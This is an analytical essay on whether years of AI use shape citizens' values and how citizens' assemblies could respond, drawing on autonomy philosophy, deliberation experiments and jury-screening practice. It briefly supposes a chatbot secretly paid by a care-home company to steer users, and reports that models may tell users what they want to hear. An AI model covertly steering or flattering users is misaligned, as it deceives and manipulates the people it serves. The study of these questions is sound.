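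People's approval of AI advice is also weak evidence that it left their values intact. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for signs that conversations with the AI model Claude could distort users' beliefs, value judgments or actions. Users gave favourable ratings to conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion more often than to rated conversations overall. But a quick rating is far less than the wholehearted endorsement Frankfurt had in mind.

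Cyr defends Frankfurt by pointing out that nobody controls the character they start with. A child's first free act comes from values supplied by genes, parents and society, so if this ruled out freedom, nobody could ever become free. This is a good reply to anyone who demands that people create their own values, but it is less helpful to an assembly. If the psychologists had altered a majority of its members overnight, they would have decided the vote, even if every member was acting freely.

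### Learning where a value came from

Christman's test includes a person's history. His original version, which Mele quotes in *History and Personal Autonomy* (1993), has three conditions. First, the person did not resist the development of a desire, or would not have resisted if they had paid attention to it. Second, this lack of resistance is not due to anything that inhibits self-reflection. Third, the person's self-reflection is minimally rational and free of self-deception. Christman's reply to Mele, *Defending Historical Autonomy* (1993), extends the test from desires to values and character traits.

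Christman presents a later version of the test in *Autonomy, Self-Knowledge, and Liberal Legitimacy*, where he asks whether learning how a trait developed would make the person disavow it. He imagines a revolutionary who discovers that she is devoted to her cause only because kidnappers once tortured her, a memory she had suppressed. If the discovery would make her reject that devotion, her autonomy is in doubt. The test concerns a person's attitude to the trait rather than to the process that produced it, so someone may think their upbringing was too strict and still pass if they accept the character it gave them.

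Suppose Ruth rereads her conversations and finds that the chatbot gave her accurate information about the strain on family carers and asked questions she still thinks fair. She would probably keep her view, and on Christman's account it would be her own. Suppose instead she learns that a care-home company had secretly paid for the chatbot to steer users towards residential care. She might reject the view, or she might resent the company but still find the reasons convincing. If she still found them convincing, the view would also be her own on Christman's account.

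Some AI users react in the way Christman describes. Sharma and colleagues found people who had sent messages drafted by AI and later regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". But they were disowning something they had done rather than a value they had held for years.

Christman's test also depends on the reflection being sound. He excludes reflection distorted by drugs, intimidation or an education that severely limits a person's chances to ask questions, but advice can shape people's standards in subtler ways. In his 1991 article, he objected to a similar account because severe conditioning could make people identify with a desire even after learning its source. Weimer (2009) similarly objects to Christman in *Beyond History* that a person's reaction depends on their present state of mind, which the manipulation may have produced.

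Reflection can also go wrong when people deny attitudes they really have. Christman gives the example of the hero of Thomas Hardy's *Jude the Obscure*, who tells himself that his love for his cousin is only friendly concern. Ruth might similarly disown a view she really holds because she is embarrassed that a chatbot helped her reach it.

### Influence that bypasses judgment

Mele's test depends on how a person acquired the value. In the 1995 version that Weimer quotes, people do not hold a value authentically if it bypassed their capacities for control over their mental lives and, as a result, they are practically unable to shed it. These capacities include the ability to assess and revise one's values.

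*Nonconsensual neurocorrectives, bypassing, and free action* (De Marco, 2021) describes two of Mele's cases. Pat was a mediocre father who worked for years to become a devoted one. Paul was a selfish father until scientists implanted Pat's family values in him overnight. Both now take out a large loan for a daughter's education, and both approve of their reasons for doing so. On Mele's account, Pat acts freely and Paul does not, although their present attitudes to their children are very similar.

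Ruth's conversations probably contained both kinds of influence. When she thought over an argument the chatbot gave her, the argument engaged her judgment. If the chatbot habitually mentioned her career first and her mother last, she may have absorbed that order of importance without assessing it. But if the other members of the assembly could talk her out of her view, she can still give it up, so the view does not meet Mele's second condition.

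A rule against all bypassing would be too broad because, as De Marco notes, many everyday influences may affect people's attitudes in this way. One philosopher he quotes mentions bad digestion and a spike in blood sugar. Upbringing is a more serious problem for such a rule. Ruth's parents took her to help her grandmother every Sunday, long before she could assess family duty for herself. A strict rule would exclude that early training more readily than the chatbot's arguments, so removing the chatbot's influence would not return her to a value she had chosen.

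Mele avoids this result by objecting only to one kind of history. His more recent condition covers people who were responsible for their long-standing values until manipulators suddenly and radically changed those values without consent, leaving them no real alternative to acting on the new ones. Young children have no long-standing values to overwrite, so the condition does not apply to their upbringing. It does not apply to Ruth's conversations either, because her view changed over four years. But Mele presents it as one way people can lose their freedom, not the only way, so the slowness of the change does not establish that her view is her own.

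The account is also incomplete about what happens later. If Paul has time to think about his new values, he will judge them by other implanted values, and De Marco reports that nobody has fully explained how he could make the new ones his own. Mele offers a partial answer: Paul might always have valued his happiness and gradually discover that his children make him happiest. An older value, untouched by the scientists, would then support the new ones. Similarly, Ruth may have cared about fairness between brothers and sisters since childhood and now think that unpaid care falls unfairly on daughters. That would connect her new view to a value the chatbot did not give her.

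### Wants that adapt to the options

Influence can also work through the options people think they have. Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (2016), first published in 1983, takes its title from the fable of a fox who can't reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. The fox doesn't miss the grapes, but only because he never expected to have them, and Elster calls a want shaped in this way an adaptive preference. He asks why a society should base its choices on what people want if the available options have already shaped those wants.

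When Ruth asked about her mother, the chatbot might have listed care homes and paid carers but not sharing the work with her brother or taking a year's leave. She might then have concluded that she could not care for her mother herself, and so decided that such care was not worth much anyway. If she now votes against payments to relatives for that reason, the assembly would be treating the lack of support for family care as evidence that people do not want it.

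People also adjust their wants deliberately, which Elster calls character planning and does not consider a fault. Ruth may have accepted that she could not both keep her job and nurse her mother, and chosen to value their weekly visits more. Colburn argues in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences* (2011) that Elster never draws a satisfactory line between character planning and unconscious adaptation. Elster can't simply object to unconscious causes, because most wants, including hunger, arise unconsciously.

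Colburn instead objects to covert influence, which can explain a person's desire only while it is hidden from them. If a cinema flashes images of ice cream too briefly for the audience to notice, people may think they want ice cream because it tastes good. Once they learn about the images, they must either find another reason for the desire or disown it. The fox's reasoning also fails once he recognises it.

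On this account, Ruth does not need to remember which conversation changed her mind. An argument she has forgotten can still be her reason if she would accept it again today. Her view would be suspect if she actually held it because of which options the chatbot presented, and would give it up once she saw that.

### Comparing AI with deliberation

Researchers can avoid judging what is going on in Ruth's mind by comparing the effect of AI with that of a process people already consider fair. In *DeliberationBench*, Hewitt, Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) use deliberative polls like the one in Dallas, and propose that influence is, other things equal, more acceptable if it moves opinions in the same direction as such polls. People who disagree about policy could still accept this standard, because it does not require them to agree on which opinions are correct.

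The researchers recruited 4,088 Americans, each of whom had one conversation with one of six AI models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. They assigned about three quarters to discuss a policy topic and the rest to talk about travel. Before and after the conversation, participants gave their opinions on proposals from four earlier deliberative polls, 65 in all. Some concerned taxes, energy and voting, and the rest concerned chatbot design.

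Proposals that had gained support in the polls also tended to gain support after the policy conversations. If there were no real relation, a result this strong would occur about 2% of the time for the general political proposals and 1% for those about chatbots. There was no significant relation after the travel conversations. This suggests that discussing the subject mattered, but the travel group was also smaller, so a real relation was more likely to go undetected.

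Two sets of results can correlate perfectly even if one is consistently biased. Suppose deliberation changes average support for three proposals by −1, 0 and +1 points, while a chatbot changes it by 0, +1 and +2. The correlation is perfect, but the chatbot has left support for every proposal one point higher than deliberation did. A strong bias on just one of the 65 proposals could also leave the overall correlation almost unchanged. Hewitt and colleagues recommend investigating large differences one by one, though their reason is that AI might sometimes inform people better than a poll does.

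They found no clear differences between the six models' effects. The effects did differ on one of the twelve topics, emissions targets, but with so many comparisons there was about an 11% chance of finding at least one difference that strong by luck. The similarity makes it less likely that one of these models was pushing users in an unusual direction. But all six could still share a bias, which would be harder for an assembly to correct because members who used different systems would arrive with the same one.

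AI and deliberation differed in some of their effects. The gap between Democrats and Republicans narrowed in the polls by 0.31 points on a ten-point scale, but did not change significantly after the AI conversations. Opinions also became more spread out after those conversations, though not significantly more than in the travel group. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that the models may have given users answers they wanted to hear, but did not test this.

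DeliberationBench is less informative about someone like Ruth. Its policy conversations lasted ten minutes on average, and the researchers measured opinions immediately afterwards. If each of 300 conversations moved her view of family duty by 0.01 points and none of the effect faded, her view would move by 3 points in total, but no experiment of this size could detect the effect of a single conversation. Such small effects may not add up. The eight-week experiment on hidden persuasion described earlier found no clear build-up, but it concerned one policy, while Ruth received advice on many parts of her life.

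Sharma and colleagues argue that small distortions can compound through the situations people end up in. If Ruth takes the distant job, she sees her mother less, and arranging paid care comes to seem normal. The researchers could analyse only single conversations, so they could not measure this compounding. In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) want developers to consider the whole path of a person's preferences, which should remain coherent, reflectively endorsed and protected from manipulation. This approach fits Ruth's case better than a ten-minute test does, but it brings back the problem that the influence itself can produce the endorsement.

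### Concealment, reach and interest

Most of these accounts give some reason to distrust concealed influence. Discovering a hidden sponsor could lead Ruth to disavow her view, as Christman's test requires. She also never consented to the sponsor's influence, which matters to Mele, and it may have worked only because she did not know about it, which is Colburn's concern. Frankfurt is the exception, since he thinks origins are irrelevant. Concealment is different from ordinary forgetting. Few people can say where they learned their ideas about family.

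How many people an influence reaches doesn't affect whether Ruth's value is her own, but it can greatly affect a vote. Parents and friends influence people in many directions, and some of these effects cancel out in a random sample. Suppose an assembly of 100 would have voted 55 to 45 for payments to relatives. If one widely used chatbot has moved six of the 55 to the other side, the payments lose 49 to 51. A single source can also spread accurate information to everyone, so reach alone doesn't make an influence unfair, but it does make any fault in the source more serious.

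An interested party has a reason to introduce such a fault. Hewitt and colleagues are especially concerned about differences from deliberation that "materially benefit the company making the model". The care-home company in Ruth's case would profit from the view it promoted. It might still be right about the strain on family carers, just as a paid lawyer may have the better argument. But jurors know whom the lawyer represents and hear from the other side, while Ruth would have thought the advice was impartial. An investigator could check the company's contracts and the chatbot's instructions for such a sponsor without deciding whether Ruth's view of her duty to her mother is her own.

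## Counterparts of jury screening for citizens who have long used AI

In November 2025, 40 people from French-speaking Switzerland met for four days at EPFL, the technical university in Lausanne, to discuss what politicians and society should do about AI. They deliberated "without using AI", according to the preamble to the EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026). The organisers chose them from volunteers among 734 people they had surveyed in the region. Of those surveyed, 87% had used at least one AI tool in the past year, so most of the 40 had probably used AI before the assembly.

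Members' earlier use of AI matters most when an assembly is asked which values AI systems should follow. If years of conversations with today's systems have moved members towards those systems' values, they will tend to endorse them, and developers could mistake the endorsement for independent approval.

### Public input on how AI should behave

In 2023, the AI company Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project collected principles from about 1,000 Americans and used them to train a model. Landemore, a political theorist who studies citizens' assemblies, recounts in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* that this model was less biased in some areas than one trained on the company's own principles. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes its performance as equal to or even better than the other model's. Landemore complains that Anthropic did not open its next set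 of principles to the public. A small internal team wrote the version published in January 2026, with input from the model and a few outside experts.

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes an exercise in which about 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked four AI-written answers to each of 5 to 20 prompts. OpenAI also had a model rank the answers according to the Model Spec, the company's published rules for how its systems should behave. People agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time. They may have agreed because the rules reflect common values, or because using ChatGPT had already shaped their idea of a good answer. Participants differed in how much they used AI, so comparing heavy and light users could help separate these explanations, although people who dislike the kind of answer the rules favor may also use AI less.

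Some countries are developing their own AI models and want these to be guided by their citizens' values. The team behind the Swiss language model Apertus wrote 11 principles for chatbots and surveyed Swiss residents about them. In 71.8% of responses, people said that chatbots should always or definitely follow the principle they were asked about (*Apertus*, 2025). *Living constitutions* (Beltoft, Vistrup and colleagues, 2026) uses Denmark as its example and proposes that citizens help write and repeatedly revise the document that sets out a national model's values. It argues that a country without such a document may end up with the norms of the leading AI companies.

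Others want standing or international assemblies. Edinburgh Futures Institute's *Citizens' assembly key to giving public a voice on AI* recommends a standing assembly on AI and society to the UK government, and the campaign Citizens' Track on AI wants citizens' deliberation at the centre of international AI governance. *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore 2026), an essay with Taiwan's cyber ambassador Audrey Tang, proposes a global assembly independent of AI companies and national governments. Independence would keep company representatives from steering the discussion, but it would not undo the influence the companies' products had already had on members.

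Landemore also has a faster plan. AI systems would first consult hundreds of millions of their users and draft a global set of principles. People would then revise the draft, first in online discussions and later in local, national and global assemblies. The draft would be a prior influence on every assembly. Landemore acknowledges that AI systems are not neutral editors, citing an investigation in which *The Economist* compared 25 leading models with the World Values Survey. The models' values were often more extreme than those of the average respondent in 88 countries, and some models were more secular or individualist than any society.

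Most court remedies for earlier influence have a possible counterpart for such assemblies.

| In court | For a citizens' assembly |
|---|---|
| Ask jurors whether they can be fair | Ask candidates whether AI has influenced their values |
| Remove people who have read a damaging report | Remove people who use AI |
| Postpone the trial | Have members stop using AI for weeks or months beforehand |
| Move the trial | Consult people who use AI less, or records from before it was common |
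| Seat people who missed the news beside those who saw it | Mix heavy users, light users and non-users |
| Hear evidence from both sides | Brief members on what AI advice tends to leave out |
| Limit what lawyers tell reporters | Limit how AI systems may influence users |

### Questioning candidates

Lawyers have started to ask prospective jurors about AI. National Law Review's *A New Threat to a Fair Trial* (2026) advises defence lawyers to ask whether jurors use generative AI and know that it sometimes gives false information. It also recommends instructions that name such tools and forbid jurors to consult them. It warns that a juror might ask a chatbot what negligence means and receive an invented legal rule. This influence would come late, during the trial, rather than from years of earlier use. Jurors' answers to the lawyers' questions might reveal that someone has used AI for years,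 but not whether it has changed their values.

An organiser could ask citizens directly, "Has AI changed your values?" This has the same weakness as asking jurors whether they can be fair. It is also harder to answer, because the question doesn't point to a specific source of influence, as a judge's question about a particular article does.

More specific questions would probably work better. Organisers could ask how often candidates use AI, whether they ask it for advice about family or politics, and when they last changed their minds after talking with it. *Predicting Juror Predisposition Using Machine Learning* (2026) describes lawyers making rapid judgements from brief questioning and short questionnaires, but an assembly's organisers have more time and can send out a long questionnaire weeks in advance.

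Even so, the questions would have to be very accurate to make much difference. Suppose AI has strongly influenced 60 of every 100 candidates on the subject the assembly will discuss. If the organisers use the questions to identify and remove 30% of them, 42 remain. If they also wrongly remove 10% of the other 40 candidates, 36 of those remain. The strongly influenced share of the remaining 78 people is 54%, so the organisers have turned away 22 people and lowered that share by only six percentage points. A panel of 40 would have about 22 strongly influenced members instead of 24.

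The next table shows what better questions would achieve if they still wrongly removed 10% of the uninfluenced candidates.

| Influenced candidates identified | Candidates left, out of 100 | Share of these who are influenced |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 78 | 54% |
| 60% | 60 | 40% |
| 90% | 42 | 14% |

The Swiss assembly had 177 people who were willing and available for all four days. With screening questions as accurate as those in the last row, about 74 would have remained for 40 seats, leaving less room to balance age, sex, education and politics. Such questions are hard to find. Researchers could test some by randomly assigning people to chatbots with different values, as in the experiments on moral dilemmas, and checking whether the answers identify the people whose views changed. But a questionnaire that detects the effect of one recent session might still miss a change that took years.

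Courts can also ask jurors about their attitudes, which predict verdicts better than promises of fairness do. Screening people by attitude is much harder to justify for an assembly. The organisers of Ruth's assembly on the care of old people could ask candidates whether the state should provide that care. Ruth thinks it should, a view she reached after years of talking with a chatbot, but other people think so because they nursed a parent. Removing everyone who holds this view would decide much of the vote before the assembly met, and would exclude a view that the assembly is supposed to represent.

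Peremptory strikes, which lawyers need not explain, have no good counterpart in an assembly either. NACDL's *2026 National Voir Dire College* (2026), a course for American criminal defence lawyers, teaches them to question jurors mainly to find people to remove, partly because this is less likely to reveal which jurors favour the defence. Courts can tolerate such tactics because the prosecutor has strikes too. An assembly has no opposing lawyers, so an organiser with unexplained strikes could shape the panel unchecked. Serra's *Stacking the Deck* (2026) recommends that even courts rely less on these strikes and judge whether they are discriminatory by their pattern instead of the lawyer's intent.

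### Excluding people who use AI

Screening out people who have used AI would exclude far too many, although most people know whether they have used ChatGPT and would not have to judge its effect on them. Only 13% of those who answered the Swiss survey had used no AI tool in the past year. If they volunteered at the same rate as everyone else, about 23 of the 177 available people were non-users, too few to fill 40 seats.

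A narrower rule excluding people who had used ChatGPT or a similar assistant would have left about 53 volunteers, since 70% of respondents had used one. Some of these 53 would have used AI in other ways, because 51% of respondents had used AI search engines and 56% had used translation or language-correction tools. The true share of non-users may be higher than in the survey, because only about a tenth of the 7,000 people invited replied, and the organisers think the technical subject may have discouraged people who felt unfamiliar with AI.

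Non-users are also likely to be older than users, and less likely to have a degree or an office job. A lottery can correct for this by favouring young graduates who avoid AI, but they would be few and might be unusual in other ways. The Swiss organisers had to correct a milder distortion. Graduates made up 44.0% of survey respondents and 49.2% of those willing and available to serve. After a weighted lottery and some replacements, they made up 37.5% of the assembly.

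AI also influences non-users through other people, so excluding users would not produce a panel free of its influence. Excluding them would also deny a vote to the people with the most experience of the subject, so an assembly on how AI should treat its users would have no members who had used AI.

### Waiting for the influence to fade

Organisers could ask members to stop using AI for some time before they meet. We can estimate how long the break would need to be from the two-week follow-up by Lyu and colleagues. The gap between people who had used the rule-based chatbot and those who had used the outcome-based one fell from 0.90 to 0.53 standard deviations for judging by rules, and from 0.98 to 0.73 for judging by outcomes.

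If the effects fade exponentially, losing the same proportion every day, these figures give their half-lives:

*Half-life = 14 days × ln 2 ÷ ln (first gap ÷ later gap)*

The half-life is about 18 days for the rule gap and 33 days for the outcome gap. An effect takes about 3.3 half-lives to fall to a tenth of its size, so members would need to spend about 61 days without AI for the rule gap to shrink that much and 110 days for the outcome gap.

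| Time without AI | Rule gap remaining | Outcome gap remaining |
|---|---|---|
| 2 days | 93% | 96% |
| 14 days | 59% | 74% |
| 61 days | 10% | 28% |
| 110 days | 2% | 10% |

Nearly all of such an effect would therefore remain after a weekend without phones. The Swiss assembly met on two weekends with 13 days between them. Even if no member had used AI during the break, 61% to 76% of such an effect would have remained at the start of the second weekend.

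These estimates rest on two measurements after a single session with a chatbot, and many different curves would fit them. For example, both measurements would fit exactly if 0.37 points of the original 0.90-point rule gap came from arguments people forgot within days and the other 0.53 points were permanent. In that case, the gap would never fall below 59% of its original size, however long people waited. The outcome results are even less certain. Among people who had used the outcome-based chatbot, the decline in outcome scores was not statistically significant, so the data do not rule out an effect that never fades.

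Under the exponential assumption, someone who has used AI daily for four years would need to wait hardly any longer for its influence to fade than someone who has used it daily for six months. If each day's conversations added the same amount of influence, and each addition had a half-life of 18 days, the total would reach nine tenths of its maximum after 61 days of use. Once the person stopped using AI, the total would take 61 days to fall to a tenth of where it stood when they stopped.

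But years of use may affect people differently from a series of separate sessions. A person may repeat a chatbot's argument to friends, take a job because of it and come to see the opinion as their own. None of this disappears when they stop talking with the chatbot. Participants in the experiment also had an earlier moral outlook to return to, which the researchers had measured a week before. Someone who began asking AI for advice at sixteen may have formed their first adult opinions with its help, and so have no earlier ones to return to.

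A long pause would also be hard to arrange. Members would have to give up AI in search engines and translation tools as well as chatbots, and 12% of the Swiss respondents used AI tools at work. Organisers could not easily check whether members complied, and people willing to give up AI for 110 days would probably differ from those who refused. A pause of a few weeks is more realistic. It would remove the influence of last-minute advice and stop further AI use from reinforcing older influence, but it may not return members to the values they held before using AI.

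### Consulting people elsewhere or from earlier

Moving a trial works when jurors in the new county have not seen the news. An organiser could similarly hold an assembly in a region where few people use AI, or give people from such regions more seats in a global assembly. This avoids asking anyone how AI has influenced them, but it changes whose values the assembly represents. A jury in Albany can decide whether a police officer in the Bronx broke the law because the same state law applies in both places, but no shared standard lets villagers in a country with little AI decide how much Swiss adults should do for their elderly parents.

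The villagers might also object to being used this way. They may care little about how AI behaves in Switzerland and have urgent questions about how it will affect their own work. They could properly advise on systems that will affect everyone, and a global assembly should include them for that reason anyway. Their lower exposure may not last long, since Landemore reports that ChatGPT and Meta AI each have about a billion monthly users.

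Records from before AI was common are another possible source. In earlier rounds of the World Values Survey, people in many countries answered questions about religion, family and authority long before ChatGPT existed. Anthropic's 2023 exercise is also useful because ChatGPT was less than a year old when the company published the results. If researchers asked a similar sample the same questions now, they could see which principles had gained or lost support.

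Old records can't replace living citizens. Someone who answered a survey in 2005 did not consider whether a chatbot should comfort a lonely child, and did not agree to have their answers decide it. Values also change for good reasons, so a society that took its principles from old surveys would discard later moral progress along with any influence from AI.

The records are more useful for comparing people who use AI heavily with similar people who don't. If AI systems are more individualist than their users and are changing their users' values, the heavy users should become more individualist faster. An assembly could learn that opinion on its subject had moved toward the values of the common AI systems, and discuss whether there were good reasons for the change. This pattern would not prove that AI was the cause, because wealth, education and migration also change values.

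### Mixed panels and balanced briefings

Organisers can recruit a mixture of people without judging who is biased. The Swiss organisers set each volunteer's chance of selection so that the panel came close to targets for age, sex, education and political views. Organisers could add a target for AI use. If 13% of members were non-users, as in the survey, an assembly of 40 would include about five.

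How organisers distribute non-users among groups also matters. The Swiss members split into five working groups. If organisers had assigned five non-users at random among groups of eight, each group would have had about a 31% chance of containing none. Placing one in each group would prevent this, and doubling the number to ten, with two per group, would spare them from arguing alone against seven users. The panel would then no longer match the population, so organisers would have to decide whether wider disagreement justified making it less representative.

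The mock-jury experiments suggest that mixing AI users with non-users could help, but they also found that jurors who had seen news about the case sometimes passed their bias on to those who had not. Non-users may have biases of their own, such as a general distrust of technology. Mixing users of different AI systems helps little if those systems share a bias.

Balanced briefings can help even when AI has influenced every member, a situation that no screening method can address. Organisers could put the assembly's question to the most popular AI systems in many wordings and count how often each consideration appears in the answers. They could then invite witnesses to speak about those that rarely appear. If chatbots rarely suggest that siblings share the care of a parent, Ruth's assembly could hear from families who do. The organisers would not need to know what any member had asked a chatbot.

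But the briefings can introduce a new bias. In a questionnaire at the end of the Swiss assembly, 39 members rated EPFL's neutrality 9.8 out of 11 on average. They also reported a more favourable view of AI than before, and the change was statistically significant. A professor from the EPFL AI Center, which organised the assembly, had given the introductory talk and spoken again on the second day. The assembly's proposals included lasting funding for AI research at EPFL and other institutions.

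Members also heard from two national politicians and a speaker from another organisation, and may have had good reasons to think better of AI. But the neutrality score is weak evidence that the briefing was balanced, for the same reason that a juror's promise is weak evidence of impartiality. Organisers would need a second group that heard different speakers to find out how much the choice of speakers mattered. A less expensive safeguard would be to let critics and supporters of AI each choose some of the witnesses.

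### Disclosure and early surveys

American agencies put some private contacts with lobbyists on the public record, and an assembly could do something similar with its members' use of AI. The Swiss members took a step towards this on the first day by telling one another in small groups how they used AI. Before the discussions begin, organisers could also ask each member which systems they use and whether they have asked those systems about the assembly's subject.

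Disclosure would help members notice when several of them are repeating the same advice from the same source. Three people may seem to support an argument independently when all of them heard it from ChatGPT. But disclosure depends on memory, and members may hide uses that embarrass them. Full chat histories would be more accurate, but they can contain medical questions, quarrels and confessions, so organisers should not demand them. Organisers could instead invite members to reread their own histories privately.

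After the vote, organisers could compare the choices of heavy and light users. With 20 of each, the margin of error on the difference would be about 31 percentage points, so they could detect only a very large difference. The Swiss survey is better suited, with about 95 non-users and 639 users, which would give a margin of about 11 points. Even then, a difference might only reflect what kind of people choose to use AI, rather than an effect of using it.

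Surveys that follow the same people for years are more informative. Researchers could ask several thousand people about their values every year, starting in adolescence if possible, and record how they use AI. Organisers could later draw an assembly from this group and would know how each member's opinions had developed. Courts seldom have such a record, because they first question jurors after the case has been in the news.

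Members could use the record too. If Ruth saw that she had put family duty first in 2022 and personal freedom first in 2026, she could ask herself what had changed her mind and whether she still found it convincing. Some members might return to their old answers just to appear consistent, so organisers should present those answers as information, not as the correct ones.

These surveys would need steady funding, consent to link the answers to later assemblies, and new participants to replace those who drop out. They would also take years to become useful. For adults who have used AI since 2022, a survey that starts now can record later changes but can't recover what they thought when they started.

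### Limits on AI systems

Judges can prevent some publicity by restricting what lawyers and witnesses tell reporters. Limits on AI systems could likewise reduce influence before it reaches anyone. A single change to a popular system can affect every user, including people who will never hear of a citizens' assembly.

Some developers have published such limits for their own systems. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) presents the Model Spec as the company's public framework for how its models behave. The principles OpenAI has tested with the public include fairness, objectivity and presenting views from across the spectrum of opinion. Outsiders can check a system against written principles, but the principles do not guarantee the result. In the experiment on value priorities described earlier, researchers told the chatbots not to argue for any value, but people's priorities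 still shifted briefly towards personal goals.

Independent researchers would need to test how conversations affect users as well as what the systems write. They would need access to new models before release, and someone would need the authority to require changes. Hidden sponsorship is easier to address because a law could forbid companies from paying for undisclosed influence on a chatbot's advice. Lyu and colleagues suggest that people may be more open to moral arguments from AI because they think it has no hidden motives. If so, telling users who built a system and what values its developers gave it might make them more careful.

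An adviser probably can't be perfectly neutral, because it has to choose what to mention first and what to leave out. Someone has to decide which values an AI system should have, and an assembly may be the fairest way to do it. But its members will already have used earlier systems, and its decision will shape the systems that members of the next assembly use. A bias could pass from one assembly to the next, with each appearing to approve it freely.

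The process proposed by Beltoft and colleagues offers some protection. They would mark each provision in the document of values as settled, contested or deliberately left open. A contested provision would include the minority's wording beside the majority's, with a record of who proposed it and why. Reviewers could then see whether the same group kept losing from one version to the next and, if so, investigate whether another group had captured the process. People who use little AI could be one of the groups reviewers track.

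In a computer simulation, the process withstood bad faith from half the citizens, provided that 75% of those on the deciding body acted in good faith. This suggests that the process can resist sabotage, but it is little evidence that it can resist prior influence, because someone who has sincerely adopted a chatbot's values is acting in good faith and would count among the 75%. The record of dissent would also miss this influence if AI had moved everyone in the same direction, because the reviewers would find a settled provision and no minority wording.

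### Whether AI can improve people's judgment

Long use of AI may bias people, but it may also make them better at deliberating. Someone who has asked a chatbot for the best case against their own opinion may arrive better prepared than someone who has discussed it only with friends who agree. In one experiment described earlier, reflective conversations with AI made people more willing to accept that they might be wrong, and the effect lasted two weeks. Screening out heavy users would also exclude those who have benefited in this way.

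Some researchers would use AI during the deliberation itself. *Position*, a paper for the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, argues that AI can make it easier for people to take part without replacing their judgment. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* discusses a system that helps people with different views find common ground. *Deliberating the algorithmic future* (2026) reports that organisers in Brussels have already combined generative AI tools with a citizens' jury on how an AI system should distribute electricity during shortages. These uses could help people who struggle to speak or read the assembly's language, but they would also let AI influence members during the closed phase.

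In *How can DelibTech strengthen citizens’ capacities to deliberate?*, published in July 2026, DemocracyNext, an organisation that promotes citizens' assemblies, argues that assemblies should strengthen people's ability to deliberate as well as produce recommendations. To tell helpful tools from harmful ones, it borrows a distinction from the scientist David Krakauer. A complementary tool leaves people with a skill they keep when the tool is taken away, as practice with an abacus improves mental arithmetic. A competitive tool does the work for them, and their own ability declines.

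*Deliberative Muscles & AI* (Chwalisz, McKinney and colleagues, 2026) names seven abilities: self-reflection, reasoning, dialogue, vulnerability (sharing one's feelings and tolerating conflict), collaboration, imagination and facilitation. Its executive summary gives examples of competitive and complementary AI for each. For self-reflection, a chatbot that guesses someone's position from their age and background is competitive, while one that asks them to explain their values and points out tensions in their reasoning is complementary. For dialogue, AI that writes a member's speech is competitive, while live translation that lets members respond to one another directly is complementary.

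Unlike screening, this approach doesn't require organisers to find out where Ruth's opinion came from, if they can help her examine it and explain it to people who disagree. They could begin months before the assembly, with practice discussions in schools, libraries and workplaces. The approach would also help people whose views come from parents, newspapers or political parties, and nobody would lose a seat for having used AI.

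The evidence for it is still limited. DemocracyNext cites studies in which participants in assemblies became more tolerant of other views and more engaged in politics, but acknowledges that researchers have not tested many of the AI tools in this way, so its classification depends partly on reasoning about what a tool is likely to do. In the experiments on jurors, people who sincerely tried to be impartial often failed to notice their own bias, so an assembly member who has learned to give better reasons might only become better at defending a view they absorbed without noticing.

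A tool for self-reflection can introduce the influence it is supposed to reveal. If an AI system asks Ruth whether her plan respects her own needs, it has already suggested which needs deserve attention. Organisers could reduce this risk by having people with opposing views write a fixed list of questions and giving it to members on paper. They could use one question to have members make the best case for the option they like least, using only what they can remember and work out for themselves. In an assembly without AI, organisers can see how well long-term users do this.
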